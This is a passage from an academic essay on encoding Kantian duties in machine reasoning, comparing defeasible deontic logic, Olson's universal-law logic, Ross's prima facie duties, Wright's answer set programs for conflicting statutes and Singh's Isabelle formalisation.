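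Defeasible rules can permit too much when two imperfect duties conflict. In an example of Kleingeld's, a student may put helping others aside to study for exams, because she also has a duty to develop her talents. If neither duty outranks the other, the two rules block each other, as they did for the dinners promised to the twins. The logic then allows her to do neither and watch television, but Kleingeld denies that inclination can justify such an exception. To represent Kleingeld's view, the designer again has to replace the separate rules with a single "or" statement, a duty to do one or the other.

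The readings may differ less about conduct than the table suggests. Wilson reports that Timmermann and the American philosopher Barbara Herman count an agent's own happiness among the moral grounds that limit aid. Some of Ann's evenings with a book could then be chances to help that are defeated by her need for rest, without which she could not remain a decent and effective person. Herman thinks this removes the need to weigh an agent's own interests against other people's. Wilson disagrees, because strangers can have equally strong claims based on need, and someone still has to decide which claim comes first. In the logic, this means ranking a rule about rest against rules about needs of varying urgency, and the duty of beneficence does not supply that ranking.

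Treating all imperfect duties as defeasible could also have a more serious consequence, which is to permit some killing for convenience. Herman has argued that a world in which everyone kills for convenience is conceivable, though nobody could rationally will it. If so, the maxim fails only the second question in Kant's test, and the duty not to kill for convenience is imperfect. As a defeasible rule, it would give way to any higher-ranked opposing rule. Kleingeld replies that the latitude applies only to acting on a maxim one has a duty to adopt, such as beneficence, and that acting on a maxim that fails either question is always wrong. On her account, both kinds of duty include a prohibition without exceptions, so a designer would write both prohibitions as strict rules.

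### A logic that derives duties from maxims

So far the designer has had to classify the duties herself. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, which derives duties from maxims and sorts them into perfect and imperfect ones. Olson writes a maxim as For(*A*, *P*), meaning that the agent does or omits *A* to achieve *P*. In his main example, Karli falsely promises to repay Jan in order to have money to travel. The corresponding universal law is that everyone who wants money to travel falsely promises to repay somebody.

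A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the background facts together with two assumptions, that the agent wills the universal law and that she also wills to act on her maxim. A maxim that nobody can prove permissible counts as forbidden. Three rules about willing matter for Karli's case. An agent wills whatever follows from what she wills, she never wills both a statement and its negation, and if she acts for a purpose, she takes her act to be a cause of it. The contradiction arises as follows:

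1. Someone besides Karli wants money to travel. Under the universal law, that person makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises of repayment only if nobody makes false ones. So nobody believes them.
3. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. So promises do not bring in money.
4. Karli wills the universal law and whatever follows from it. So she wills that her own promise does not bring her money.
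5. In willing to act on her maxim, she also wills that her promise does bring her money. This contradicts line 4.

Olson calls this a contradiction in conception, because Karli wills both that her act causes its purpose and that it does not. Such a contradiction yields a perfect duty. A contradiction in the will concerns something an agent needs in order to will anything. Suppose that, to have time for leisure, Karli never helps anyone. Everybody wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But nobody survives without some help, so Karli wills a world in which she is dead, although she must be alive to will anything. This yields an imperfect duty to help sometimes and to some extent.

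Whether a duty counts as perfect or imperfect depends on the background facts Olson chooses. In another example, Karli murders a rival for a job. In a world where everyone did this, some other candidate would murder Karli, so the murder would not get her the job securely. Olson therefore classifies the prohibition as a perfect duty, but notes that Herman classifies such cases as contradictions in the will. If a program turned Olson's categories directly into strict and defeasible rules, whether another rule could defeat the ban on murder would depend on how this dispute was settled.

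In this logic, adding facts does not cancel a prohibition. The contradiction in Karli's case follows by classical logic, so it still follows if we add that her mother is dying abroad or that Jan is rich, provided the facts remain consistent. The same is true of the prohibition on never helping, so perfect and imperfect duties are both strict in this respect. But each prohibition covers only one act for one purpose. If Karli wants the money for medicine, her maxim is different and needs its own derivation. Olson does not prove a strict rule against false promises in general.

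Permissions are less secure, because they depend on the absence of a contradiction, and a new fact may introduce one. Suppose Karli intends to repay Jan. Her maxim is permissible at first. But if we add the fact that somebody has made a false promise of repayment, then by the assumption in line 2 nobody believes such promises any more, so nobody can raise money by making one. Karli therefore contradicts herself when she wills to raise money by an honest promise, and all honest borrowing of this kind becomes impermissible because one person lied. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most". Permissions are also harder to compute. A program can confirm a prohibition by finding a proof, but no program can confirm every permission, because first-order logic has no general method for showing that a proof does not exist.

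The duty to help that Olson derives has an odd purpose. He defines an act as obligatory for a purpose when omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible. Karli may not refuse all help for the sake of leisure, so she must help at least one person *for the sake of leisure*. "At least one" matches the existential claim in the second encoding of beneficence, but the purpose is hers and not the other person's. Olson's general definition of an imperfect duty requires the agent to adopt the end that the maxim contradicted. That does not fix this, because the end in this case is Karli's own survival.

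Another problem comes from the rule that an agent takes her act to be a cause of its purpose. Suppose the background facts include the fairly obvious one that helping other people does not produce leisure. Then Karli contradicts herself if she wills to help for the sake of leisure, so the logic forbids the same maxim it requires. A better definition would drop the purpose from the derived duty or replace it with other people's happiness.

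### Four places where a conclusion can give way

Olson's logic treats its background facts as strict. The philosopher Thomas Powers had earlier suggested using defaults at this point. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, worries that a simple consistency test may be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that are obviously contradictory. One could add subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules, but the inference may then be nonmonotonic. In a paper first published in 2006, Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three views of how Kant's test works:

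- mere consistency, where the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts
- commonsense practical reasoning, which uses nonmonotonic logic
- coherency, where the machine fits each new maxim into a system of maxims, much as a person revises her beliefs

Dyoub and colleagues explain that on the commonsense view, Reiter's default logic could represent the conditions that defeat a maxim. They also note that nobody had implemented the three views, and that the coherency view leaves it unclear how a machine would update its system of maxims.

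Defaults in the *background facts* would solve the problem of the single liar. If the assumption in line 2 becomes a default, so that lenders ordinarily stop believing promises when false ones are common, one lie no longer makes honest borrowing impermissible. But the machine may then no longer prohibit false promises. Suppose we add that every lender in Karli's world holds a borrower's watch as security and lends whether or not she believes the borrower. A false promise then still brings in money, and the contradiction disappears. The machine drops the duty not to promise falsely because the argument for it no longer holds, not because another duty outweighs it. Hope's version of the test avoids this because it does not depend on how lenders behave.

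Defaults can also help classify an act. Karli says, "I'll pay you back in the spring", without intending to repay. Like the household assistant's false remark, this may be a line in a play. A rule that excludes rehearsals does not permit false promises, because a line spoken in rehearsal is not a false promise. Even Kant's strictest duties need such judgements, since someone has to decide which acts they cover.

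A default in *the norm itself*, by contrast, allows a duty to be overridden even when the facts are not in dispute. Suppose one rule says that people ordinarily ought not to make false promises, and a higher-ranked rule requires making one to pay for a child's medicine. Everyone agrees that the promise is false and that lenders rely on promises, but the higher-ranked rule still overrides the duty. Ross called a duty that can be overridden in this way a prima facie duty. A perfect duty cannot be overridden by a rule that rests on what the agent wants.

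Finally, the *ranking of norms* can be a default, as in Horty's example of the state and national laws on patient records. If a new default ranks honesty lower, the wording of the honesty rule stays the same, but other rules override it in some cases where it used to override them.

Writing a duty as a strict rule removes defeasibility only from the norm itself. If the designers put a strict rule against false promises into the theory, the machine no longer uses facts about lenders, so defaults about lenders cannot affect the rule. If the machine derives the rule from its own test of maxims, the rule is only as secure as the defaults in that test. In both cases, classifying an act as a false promise still matters, because a strict rule is beyond defeat only when the theory definitely proves its premise, and otherwise the ranking of the rules matters too.

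Conclusions drawn from the same strict rule can therefore be open to defeat for one reasoner but not for another. Karli knows that she does not intend to repay Jan, so for her it is a fact that the promise is false. A program that screens loan requests can only infer her intention from her debts and past conduct, so an opposing rule may defeat its conclusion that she ought not to make the promise. A machine that keeps an explicit record of its own plans can treat its intentions as facts, as Karli can, but it must usually infer whether what it says about the world is true.

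Kant's footnote on exceptions may require less than a strict rule. If it excludes only exceptions in favour of inclination, a defeasible rule can satisfy it as long as no rule that could defeat it has the agent's wants among its premises. A program could check each new rule for such premises. It would have to check the classification rules too, because someone who wants the money may persuade herself that "I'll pay you back in the spring" was a forecast rather than a promise.

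## Conflicting duties, grounds of obligation and prima facie duties

Kant's footnote on exceptions concerns an agent who would rather not do her duty, not one who can fulfil one duty only by failing in another. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:224), Kant calls such a collision of duties inconceivable, since two opposed acts cannot both be practically necessary. An agent may, however, have two *grounds of obligation*, one or other of which is not sufficient to bind her. When two grounds conflict, Kant says that the stronger ground prevails, not that the stronger obligation takes precedence. On this view Ann, who has promised to meet Ben and then sees a child drowning, has two grounds of obligation but only one duty.

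Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, reads Kant's denial that duties can conflict mainly as a point about the word "duty". Two moral considerations can still conflict, but Kant will not call both of them duties, because a duty is an unconditional "ought". Salam also notes that Kant may mean either that one ground is insufficient while the other binds by itself, or that neither binds until the agent has considered the other. Every ground can be defeated on the second reading, but some may not be defeasible on the first.

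Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, argues that Kant's moral theory does not allow genuine dilemmas. Conflicts arise only between grounds, which are defeasible, and only in the sphere of ethical duty, not that of duties of right, which a state may enforce. The agent therefore never has a duty to do two incompatible things, which preserves the principle that "ought" implies "can". Even an outweighed ground comes from a valid argument that she correctly judges to apply to her situation, which explains why she may have something left to do afterwards and may reasonably feel regret. Timmermann admits that it is difficult to say in theory what makes one ground stronger than another.

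### Whether an imperfect duty can prevail

Kant does not say at 6:224 whether the ground of an imperfect duty can be the stronger one. Mark D. White thinks it can, and that the ground for saving an innocent life may outweigh the ground for telling the truth. Gregory Salmieri disagrees in Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty*. He had resolved as a teenager to take every chance to play the guitar in public, and a bar manager then asked whether he was over 21. He argues that the duty to develop his talents did not require him to play the guitar, or to play it at every opportunity, so the ground of his resolution did not bind him as the ban on lying did. Salmieri adds that an innocent life cannot ground a duty for Kant at all, because the only ground is that the agent cannot will the contrary maxim as a universal law.

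The guitar case is easy, because someone who misses one evening can develop his talents on another. Daniel Statman has used this kind of reason to argue that perfect and imperfect duties never conflict. Salam answers that beneficence sometimes requires one particular act. Being willing to help other people on other days does not help the person whose life is in danger now.

Salam collects three other texts that support Salmieri's view of Kant better than the guitar example does. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant separates laws that provide merely a ground of obligation, such as those based on people's needs, from laws that in fact obligate, such as those based on their rights. Notes from his lectures describe a man who has saved money to repay a debt when a friend who once helped him falls into distress. The debt binds absolutely, even though the creditor is rich and the delay would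 not hurt the debtor. In another lecture example, a witness's testimony would harm his father or benefactor. His ties to them are only grounds (*rationes obligandi*), while truthfulness is a *ratio obligans*, a reason sufficient to bind him.

Salam accepts that Kant gave perfect duties absolute priority but thinks he was wrong to. He counts twelve ways in which Kant distinguishes perfect from imperfect duties and argues that none of them supports the priority. He concludes that the perfect duty overrides the imperfect one in some conflicts, and that in all others the agent may choose between them. In Horty's logic, this would mean ranking some perfect duties above imperfect ones and leaving the other pairs unranked, so no imperfect duty would rank above a perfect one. This seems too weak for Ann's case, since at best she would be free to choose between rescuing the child and going to lunch.

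*Can Kant tell us what to do?* (2023) rejects both sides of the dispute. It considers a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. The duty not to kill and the duty to save lives both rest on what every rational being could accept, so neither has the stronger ground. Both remain binding even when nobody can fulfil both, and the only acceptable maxim is to strive to save everyone. The article answers the objection that "ought implies can" with Kant's remark that we need only be able to approach a duty's fulfilment indefinitely. But it concedes that Kant's ethics cannot settle such a case without more information about the circumstances, so a machine at the switch would still have no instruction.

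### Ross's prima facie duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the engagement. As Ross reads him, Kant does not let the duty to relieve distress override the duty to keep promises. G. E. Moore's theory, that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible, permits breaking this promise but also too many others. If keeping a promise would do one person 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would do someone else 1,001, the theory requires breaking it. Ross thinks promises normally come first and give way only when the promise is comparatively trivial and the good at stake is very great.

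Ross calls an act a prima facie duty if it is of some kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty proper if it were not also of another morally significant kind. He apologises for the phrase, since a prima facie duty is not strictly a duty, but nor is it a mere appearance, because the promise is an objective feature of the situation. Ross compares it to a force acting on a body. Gravity gives the body a tendency to move in one direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces together. Similarly, whether an act is a duty proper depends on its whole nature, and no general description of an act guarantees that it is right.

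The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) states his test for the actual duty as the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. His notion and Kant's compare as follows:

| | Kant's grounds of obligation | Ross's prima facie duties |
|---|---|---|
| What gives way | A ground, never a duty | A prima facie duty, never a duty proper |
| What remains afterwards | On Timmermann's reading, something left to do and a form of regret | Compunction, and a duty to make it up to the promisee |
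| What decides the winner | The stronger ground, with no general measure of strength | The balance of rightness over wrongness, which takes judgement |
| Whether every duty is open to defeat | Disputed; in the texts Salam collects, perfect duties never lose to imperfect ones | Yes, though some are weightier in general |

The first two rows are nearly the same for both philosophers. In the third, Ross goes further than Kant by denying that any principle lets us derive our actual duty from the prima facie ones. He compares judging our actual duty to judging how beautiful a poem is on the whole, and thinks the result can never be more than probable opinion. John Rawls objected that a theory with several principles and no rational way of weighing them is only "half a conception".

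### Grounds as defaults and duties as conclusions

A designer could write each ground as a default and reserve the word "duty" for what the agent ought to do once the whole theory has been evaluated. On Horty's sceptical account, duties then never conflict, as Kant claims at 6:224, provided the theory has an extension and the facts are consistent. A defeated default remains triggered, so the ground it represents is still a reason for regret. On the credulous account, the person who promised dinner to both twins has two conflicting duties, so Kant's claim is false.

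Even on the sceptical account, this preserves little that is distinctive of Kant, because Ross also holds that only one of two conflicting prima facie duties becomes the duty proper. Ann's theory contains the same defaults whether the designer calls her promise a ground of obligation or a prima facie duty. Logicians have long used defeasible logics to model Ross's notion. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013), for example, cites Asher and Bonevac's 1996 paper "Prima facie obligation".

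The ranking of defaults could represent the difference between perfect and imperfect duties. If every default for a perfect duty outranks every default for an imperfect one, Ann must go to lunch while the child drowns, which Ross would reject. But another default could still exclude the default for a perfect duty, so the ranking alone would not make that duty strict. A ranking also doesn't fully represent Ross's view, because he thinks there are no general rules for comparing prima facie duties.

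Kant's contrast between a mere ground and a reason sufficient to bind suggests another encoding in defeasible deontic logic, with sufficient reasons as strict rules and mere grounds as defeasible ones. No imperfect duty can then defeat a perfect duty whose premises are certain. But two sufficient reasons can oppose each other. In one of Salam's examples, someone promises one person to do something and another person not to do it. Two strict rules would prove both duties, the collision that Kant calls inconceivable. Salam thinks it unclear whether perfect duties can conflict without earlier wrongdoing by the agent, but a machine that had made both promises would have both duties however it came to make them.

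Duties expressed as strict rules cannot be defeated, but they can conflict. Defaults can prevent these conflicts, but only by leaving every duty open to defeat. Kant wanted duties that never conflict and cannot be defeated, which requires someone to ensure that the strict rules are consistent in every situation that can arise. In law, Wright gives this task to public institutions.

### Consistency as a demand on law

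In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) follows Timmermann in holding that grounds of obligation can conflict only in ethics. Legal duties concern only outward conduct, so a person's grounds for acting are irrelevant to them. Someone who performs a contract purely for fear of a lawsuit has still performed it. Laws themselves can nevertheless conflict. For example, a law requiring drivers to stop at stop signs conflicts with a law against stopping in front of a military base if someone puts up a stop sign there. Wright therefore reads Kant's claim that duties cannot conflict as a requirement that enforceable laws must meet, since it would be false as a description of actual laws.

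The demand comes from Kant's philosophy of law. Among equals, each person has a right to do what seems right and good to her, without depending on anyone else's opinion. Even well-meaning people will therefore wrong each other when their rights are in dispute, unless a public authority makes, applies and enforces common laws. Such laws are legitimate only if everyone could consent to them, and nobody could consent to arbitrary force. If one law requires an act and another forbids it, no one can tell whether force against the agent is rightful. The authority must therefore remove the conflict, and Wright adds that the resulting laws must be precise and have at least a minimal rational justification.

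This interpretation of 6:224 is open to question. The passage belongs to the introduction to the whole *Metaphysics of Morals*, which covers ethics as well as law, and Kant derives his claim from the concept of duty. A demand that legislators can fail to meet is also weaker than a proof that collisions of duties are inconceivable. However, the demand does give programmers a goal when the laws they encode are inconsistent.

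### The killer who is a minor

Wright illustrates the approach with the two statutes that require punishment for intentional killers and forbid punishing minors. Let k stand for "she has killed intentionally", m for "she is a minor" and p for "she should be punished". In answer set programming, `:-` means "if", a minus sign denies a statement outright, and `not` means that the program cannot establish it. The first program makes each statute an explicit exception to the other:

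```
k.  m.
p  :- k, not m.    % statute on killing
-p :- m, not k.    % statute on minors
```

To find an answer set, the solver guesses a set of statements, deletes every rule with a `not` condition that the guess contradicts, ignores the remaining `not` conditions and draws all the conclusions it can. If these conclusions match the guess, the guess is an answer set. In this program, the facts k and m delete both rules, so the only answer set is {k, m}, which gives the court no conclusion about punishment.

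Wright's second program turns the statutes into defaults, each of which applies unless the program establishes the opposite conclusion:

```
k.  m.
p  :- k, not -p.
-p :- m, not p.
```

Testing the guess {k, m, p} removes the last rule, because the guess contains p. The other rule then yields p from k, so the guess passes. The guess {k, m, −p} passes by the same reasoning, so the program now has two answer sets, one for punishment and one against.

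Neither set states which statute has given way, and Wright wants the law to be precise about this. Simply adding `not q1` to one rule and `not q2` to the other, where q1 and q2 mean that the first or second statute is qualified, does not work. Without rules for deriving q1 or q2, both statutes apply, the conclusions contradict each other and there is no answer set. The third program supplies those rules, together with a fact, a, which records that someone has acted:

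```
k.  m.  a.
p  :- k, not q1.
q1 :- a, not p.
-p :- m, not q2.
q2 :- a, not -p.
```

It has three answer sets. Besides the facts, they contain the following:

- q1 and −p: the statute on killing is qualified, and she should not be punished.
- q2 and p: the statute on minors is qualified, and she should be punished.
- q1 and q2: both statutes are qualified, and nothing follows about punishment.

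Wright then adds a constraint that rejects any answer set containing neither p nor −p, because a court has to decide the case. This removes the third set.

This constraint is needed even when the statutes do not conflict. If the killer is an adult, the third program has one answer set in which she should be punished and another in which the statute on killing is qualified for no reason. The constraint removes the second answer set, but as written, it also leaves the program with no answer set for an adult who has killed nobody, because neither statute applies and the program cannot produce a ruling. The designer should require a ruling only when at least one statute applies.

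### Choosing an answer set

A sceptical reasoner would accept only what the two remaining answer sets share, which is the facts. Wright rejects this because the killer must either be punished or not, and without an authoritative ruling either outcome would be wrongfully coercive. In *Rightful Machines* she argues that a court cannot avoid a conflict of legal duties by refusing to hear the case, since its refusal would in effect create a new rule permitting whatever the agent chose to do. She therefore wants credulous reasoning, by which she means choosing exactly one answer set and drawing further conclusions from it. If punishment always means prison, only one of the sets leads to an obligation to imprison the minor. Horty's credulous account of "ought" would instead give the court both an obligation to punish and an obligation not to.

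One may object that the program leaves out the hardest part, because it finds two consistent answers but gives no reason to prefer either. If a machine acted on whichever answer the solver printed first, it would be using the arbitrary force that Wright's argument rules out. Wright criticised weakened deontic logics for leaving the court without a ruling, but her own program also gives no ruling until somebody outside it chooses between the answers.

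Wright replies that the choice belongs to a public authority, because reason alone does not settle disputed rights. Within the limits of justice, it does not matter which way the authority decides. She imagines a self-driving car that cannot brake in time to avoid five people illegally crossing a motorway, and would kill a motorcyclist if it swerved. If makers are liable for every death regardless of fault, they will program the car to swerve, because one death costs them less than five. If the victims' own fault bars any claim, they will program it to drive on. Wright considers both legal regimes rightfully enforceable.

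This is a good answer when the law has settled the matter. If it has not, the car must act before any court can rule, and Wright holds that an agent who decides such a case for herself acts lawlessly unless the law has granted her that discretion. The answer sets would then be most useful before the car is on the road, when legislators and manufacturers could use them to identify which conflicts still need a ruling.

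Once an authority has ruled, programmers can write the decision into the rules. Wright's example is a fatal shooting in self-defence. Her program first produces two answer sets. One forbids the shooting and qualifies the rule on self-defence, and the other permits it and qualifies the rule against murder. Criminal law has long accepted self-defence as a justification, so Wright adds it as an explicit exception to the rule against murder, and only the answer set permitting the shooting remains. The exception disables the rule rather than outweighing it, so the shooter has no unmet legal duty in the program. Kant suggests that the shooter may still have had an ethical reason to spare the attacker.

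The selected answer set contains no conflicting duties, but even the ban on murder remains a default. Wright keeps the general qualification in that rule, so the rule can give way if a court accepts a defence of insanity or necessity.

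## Exceptions written into the maxim or left to defeat the rule

In Wright's program, the rule against murder includes an exception for self-defence. She could instead have stated the rule without the exception and ranked a rule about self-defence above it. Kant preferred to write exceptions into the law. In an unpublished note (23:384), which Samuel Kahn paraphrases in *Generating General Duties from the Universalizability Tests*, Kant distinguishes laws stated with universality from laws stated with mere generality. "Nobody may deceive" has mere generality if some deception is permissible. A law with universality has no counterexamples, because it includes the conditions under which people may do what it otherwise forbids. Kant thought laws should have universality, since people who have only a general law will make exceptions haphazardly.

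Kant published a similar argument in *Towards Perpetual Peace* (1795). As Brecher and Hirsch (2025) explain in *Kant on Permissive Law*, he criticises statutes that forbid something and then add numbered exceptions as cases come up. He thinks the legislator should instead put the conditions into the formula of the prohibition. In his main example, no state may acquire another by inheritance or purchase, and a state that has already done so must restore the other's freedom. It may delay if acting too early would defeat the purpose, but not for ever. The other state's freedom is the reason for both the prohibition and the exception, so it also limits how far the exception extends.

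The statutes Kant criticises also write down their exceptions, so writing them down isn't enough. A principle must also determine which exceptions belong in the law. Some laws have no exceptions. Notes from Kant's lectures distinguish prohibitions that hold in all circumstances from those that hold in most cases, and only the latter leave room for a permission.

### Laws under revision

Korsgaard adds a third category, provisional universality. If we regard a rule as merely general, we don't have to change it when we meet an exception, because we expected some. If we regard it as provisionally universal, we have to revise it to account for the exception, which brings it closer to a rule without exceptions. In logical terms, a merely general rule resembles a default, which stays the same when new facts change the conclusions, while a provisionally universal rule resembles a strict rule that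 the reasoner replaces when it fails.

Kahn has two objections to this reading of Kant. First, Kant's general duties are conclusions of arguments, so it makes no sense to revise them directly. If a duty turns out to have an exception, one of the premises was inaccurate, and the reasoner should correct the premise, discard the old duty and derive a new one. Second, Kant expected exceptions and did not revise his duties to include them. The borrower in the *Groundwork* knows the law against lying but still asks whether he may lie when he needs money. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant follows his duties with casuistical questions about possible exceptions but leaves the duties unchanged. Kahn compares these duties to back-of-the-envelope calculations.

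Correcting a premise and then deriving "nobody may deceive, except in agreed games" gives the same revised law that Korsgaard describes, so Kahn's first objection makes little difference to the result. It does matter for a machine that derives its own duties, because if a programmer edits only the derived duty, the machine can still derive other bad duties from the faulty premise. Kahn's second objection has better support in Kant's text, though the example of the borrower is weak evidence, since under the test he may not lie. Kant's demand for universality is also a reason to revise a law that is not universal.

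Such revision may never be complete. In *Normative Defeaters* (2015), Bagnoli reports Hart's view that new cases can always reveal further exceptions to a concept such as contract. When one appears, a judge has to consider whether the rule can include it without losing its basic meaning.

### A ban on deceiving, written in two ways

Suppose a household assistant plays a bluffing card game with its owner. It has a duty not to deceive, but she has agreed to a game in which players bluff, so it may claim to have a strong hand when it has a weak one. It may not do so if the game has a stake she doesn't know about, for example if the loser will have to pay for an upgrade. In defeasible deontic logic, the designers could write:

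```
p1: deceptive ⇒_O ¬say
p2: game ⇒_P say
p3: deceptive, hidden ⇒_O ¬say
p2 > p1,  p3 > p2
```

Here "say" means the assistant makes the statement, "game" means the statement is a move in an agreed game, and "hidden" means there is an undisclosed stake.

To compile these rules into one, the designers start with the counter-exception. Rule p3 defeats p2, so the permission to bluff holds only when there is a game and no hidden stake. That permission defeats p1, so the ban holds whenever a statement is deceptive and the permission does not apply:

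```
deceptive ∧ ¬(game ∧ ¬hidden) → O¬say
```

This rule has no exceptions outside its own condition. When the assistant has all the facts, both versions give the same results:

| The deceptive statement is made | With priorities | With the single rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outside any game | p1 applies, so the ban holds | The condition is true, so the ban holds |
| In a game with no hidden stake | p2 defeats p1, so the assistant may bluff | The condition is false, so there is no ban |
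| In a game with a hidden stake | p3 defeats p2, so the ban holds | The condition is true, so the ban holds |

The results can differ when facts are missing. Suppose the assistant knows that a statement is deceptive but has no information about games or stakes. With priorities, p1 applies and the ban holds. With the single rule, no ban follows, because the assistant can't prove that the statement is not a move in a fair game. If the designers treat whatever is not forbidden as permitted, the assistant is permitted to deceive people until it learns that they are not playing a game.

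The designers can avoid this by having the program assume there is no game unless it can establish one, as `not` does in answer set programming. But then the assistant has to withdraw the ban when it learns of a game, so its reasoning is nonmonotonic again. The exception can be defeated through the rule's condition instead of through a ranking.

Now suppose the designers want to let the assistant deceive its owner to keep a pleasant surprise, such as a birthday party. With priorities, they add one rule and one ranking and leave everything else alone:

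```
p4: surprise ⇒_P say
p4 > p1
```

In the single rule, they have to edit the condition, for example by adding "∧ ¬surprise" at the end.

Both changes have the same fault. Suppose the assistant bluffs so that its owner loses a hand and, without knowing it, pays for her own party. All four prioritised rules apply. Rule p3 defeats p2, but nothing outranks p4, so the ban fails and the assistant may take her money. The edited single rule allows this too, because its condition is false whenever there is a surprise. To protect the owner, the designers must add the ranking p3 > p4, or rewrite the single rule:

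```
deceptive ∧ (hidden ∨ (¬game ∧ ¬surprise)) → O¬say
```

The number of changes is about the same in this small example. But anyone editing the single rule will see the clause about hidden stakes, while someone adding p4 to a long list of rules may never look at p3.

The single rule becomes harder to manage as exceptions are added. Suppose there are ten, each with its own counter-exception. The prioritised version needs 21 rules and 20 rankings. The single rule needs ten bracketed clauses, each requiring that an exception be absent or its counter-exception present. Basic defeasible deontic logic does not allow "or" in a rule's premises, so designers who use it would have to split the single rule into 1,024 strict rules, one for each combination of these alternatives. They can reduce the number to 21 by introducing ten intermediate terms, each meaning that a particular exception does not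 apply.

### Losing the record of what was overridden

During a fair game, p1 still applies, but p2 defeats it. The proof therefore shows that the assistant made a deceptive statement, that a duty counted against it, and which rule permitted it. A single rule with the exception written in doesn't apply during the game, just as it doesn't apply when the assistant tells the truth, so an auditor who saw only which duties applied could not tell a bluff from an honest remark.

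For the card game this hardly matters, since a player who has agreed to bluffing has nothing to complain about. In other cases, a person still owes something after an exception applies. Bagnoli describes someone who has promised to return a borrowed book. If the lender lets him keep it until he has finished reading it, he still has to return it later. If she gives him the book, he no longer has to return it. The rule "return the book, unless the lender agrees that you may keep it" does not distinguish these two cases.

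Kant's example from international law raises the same difficulty. A state that may delay restoring another's freedom must still work towards restoring it. Brecher and Hirsch argue that the state is permitted to delay, rather than committing a wrong that the law tolerates, because a law would contradict itself if it forbade an act and also allowed people to break the prohibition. The compiled rule can represent this permission, but the duty to work towards restoration needs a separate rule.

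Designers can keep the record and still use the compiled rule. They can store the prioritised rules as source code and run the compiled version, or label each exception, much as Wright's program marks which statute a court has qualified. The compiled version also suits strict duties. If it is a strict rule and its condition is definitely established, no rule added later can outrank it, so a duty can have exceptions and still be strict. But being strict in this sense is not enough to make a duty perfect in Kant's sense, because "Never deceive anyone, except when it suits you" can also be a strict rule with its exception written in.

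### The tailoring problem

An agent who writes exceptions into her own maxim can choose ones that suit her, which gives rise to the tailoring objection to Kant's universal law test. Singh's example is the maxim of lying for easy money whenever one's name is John Doe. If everyone acted on it, only people called John Doe would lie. There are too few of them to destroy general trust, so their lies would still work and the maxim would pass. Without the name, the maxim would fail. Anyone can tailor a maxim in the same way by adding a description that fits only them.

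A badly chosen circumstance can also make a harmless maxim fail. Suppose a man intends to marry the man he hopes to share his life with, and the only circumstance in his maxim is that he is a man. Singh mentions critics who worry that if all men acted on this maxim, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians often reply that the maxim should start "when I love a man", which everyone can act on. This reply seems right, but it depends on knowing that people usually marry for love, which the test does not tell us.

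### Singh's implementation

Singh follows Onora O'Neill in including circumstances in the maxim. Her program represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), read as "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". It runs in Isabelle, software that checks formal proofs and helps to find them. Singh adds Kant's test as an axiom to an existing implementation of Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic, in about 100 lines of code. Her definitions work as follows:

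- An agent wills a maxim if she does A whenever C holds.
- A maxim is effective for her if G comes about when she wills it and does not come about when she doesn't.
- A maxim is not universalizable if it is not effective for her when everyone wills it.
- If a maxim is well formed and not universalizable, it is prohibited.

This follows Korsgaard's view that a maxim fails the test if it would defeat its own purpose when everyone acted on it. But the program's representation of circumstances does not fit the John Doe case well, because C is true or false of a whole world, not of each person in it. If everyone wills John Doe's maxim, everybody lies in any world where he has that name. The program therefore cannot express the tailored law, under which only people called John Doe lie. It could do so only if C applied to individuals, as A already does, and then the tailoring problem would return.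 Singh acknowledges that her system cannot decide which circumstances are morally relevant and leaves that to future work.

Her main results, proved in Isabelle, are that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. She defines a lie as a known falsehood told for a goal that requires somebody to believe it, and a joke as a known falsehood told for a goal that does not. She also assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. Lying therefore defeats its own purpose when everyone does it, but joking does not.

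However, the printed proof about lying does not use this argument. None of its steps cites the assumption about trust, or even the assumption that the maxim is about lying. The definition of a well-formed maxim seems to explain this. Singh wants to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", because the axiom is inconsistent if it covers them. Her formula requires both C → G and C → A(s) to be false in every world, where s is the agent. A conditional of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so for any well-formed maxim, the circumstances hold in every world, the agent does not act and the goal is not achieved.

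It follows that the agent never wills the maxim, so there is no world in which everyone wills it. Any such maxim then counts as not universalizable, whatever its content, and the axiom prohibits it. The proof about joking starts from the same condition, so either the system allows a maxim to be both permissible and prohibited, or that proof's assumptions are inconsistent. Singh also proves that lying to a murderer at the door is permissible, and notes that this proof does not use her common-sense assumptions about belief.

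A weaker condition would match her explanation better. It could require only that the circumstances hold without the act in some world, and without the goal in some possibly different world. The argument about trust would then work as she describes it, though she would have to recheck that the axiom is consistent.

Singh compares her formalisation with the base logic and Moshe Kroy's 1976 version on eight tests, including whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit acts, such as killing, that remain possible even when everyone does them. The base logic passes none, Kroy's version passes two and hers passes all eight. But an axiom that prohibits every maxim it covers will easily pass a test of whether it can prohibit something. None of the eight tests checks whether a harmless maxim is permissible or whether a tailored one fails.

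### Leaving circumstances out

Olson includes only an act and a purpose in a maxim. He agrees that circumstances matter morally but leaves them out for now because they would let people tailor their maxims. His logic also removes names when it forms the universal law, so the law for Karli's false promise does not mention Jan, and John Doe would gain nothing by putting his name in his maxim.

Karli could still tailor the purpose. Suppose he wants money to photograph a particular species of moth on the one night it hatches, and nobody else wants money for that. The derivation of the contradiction then fails at its first step, which requires another person with the same purpose.

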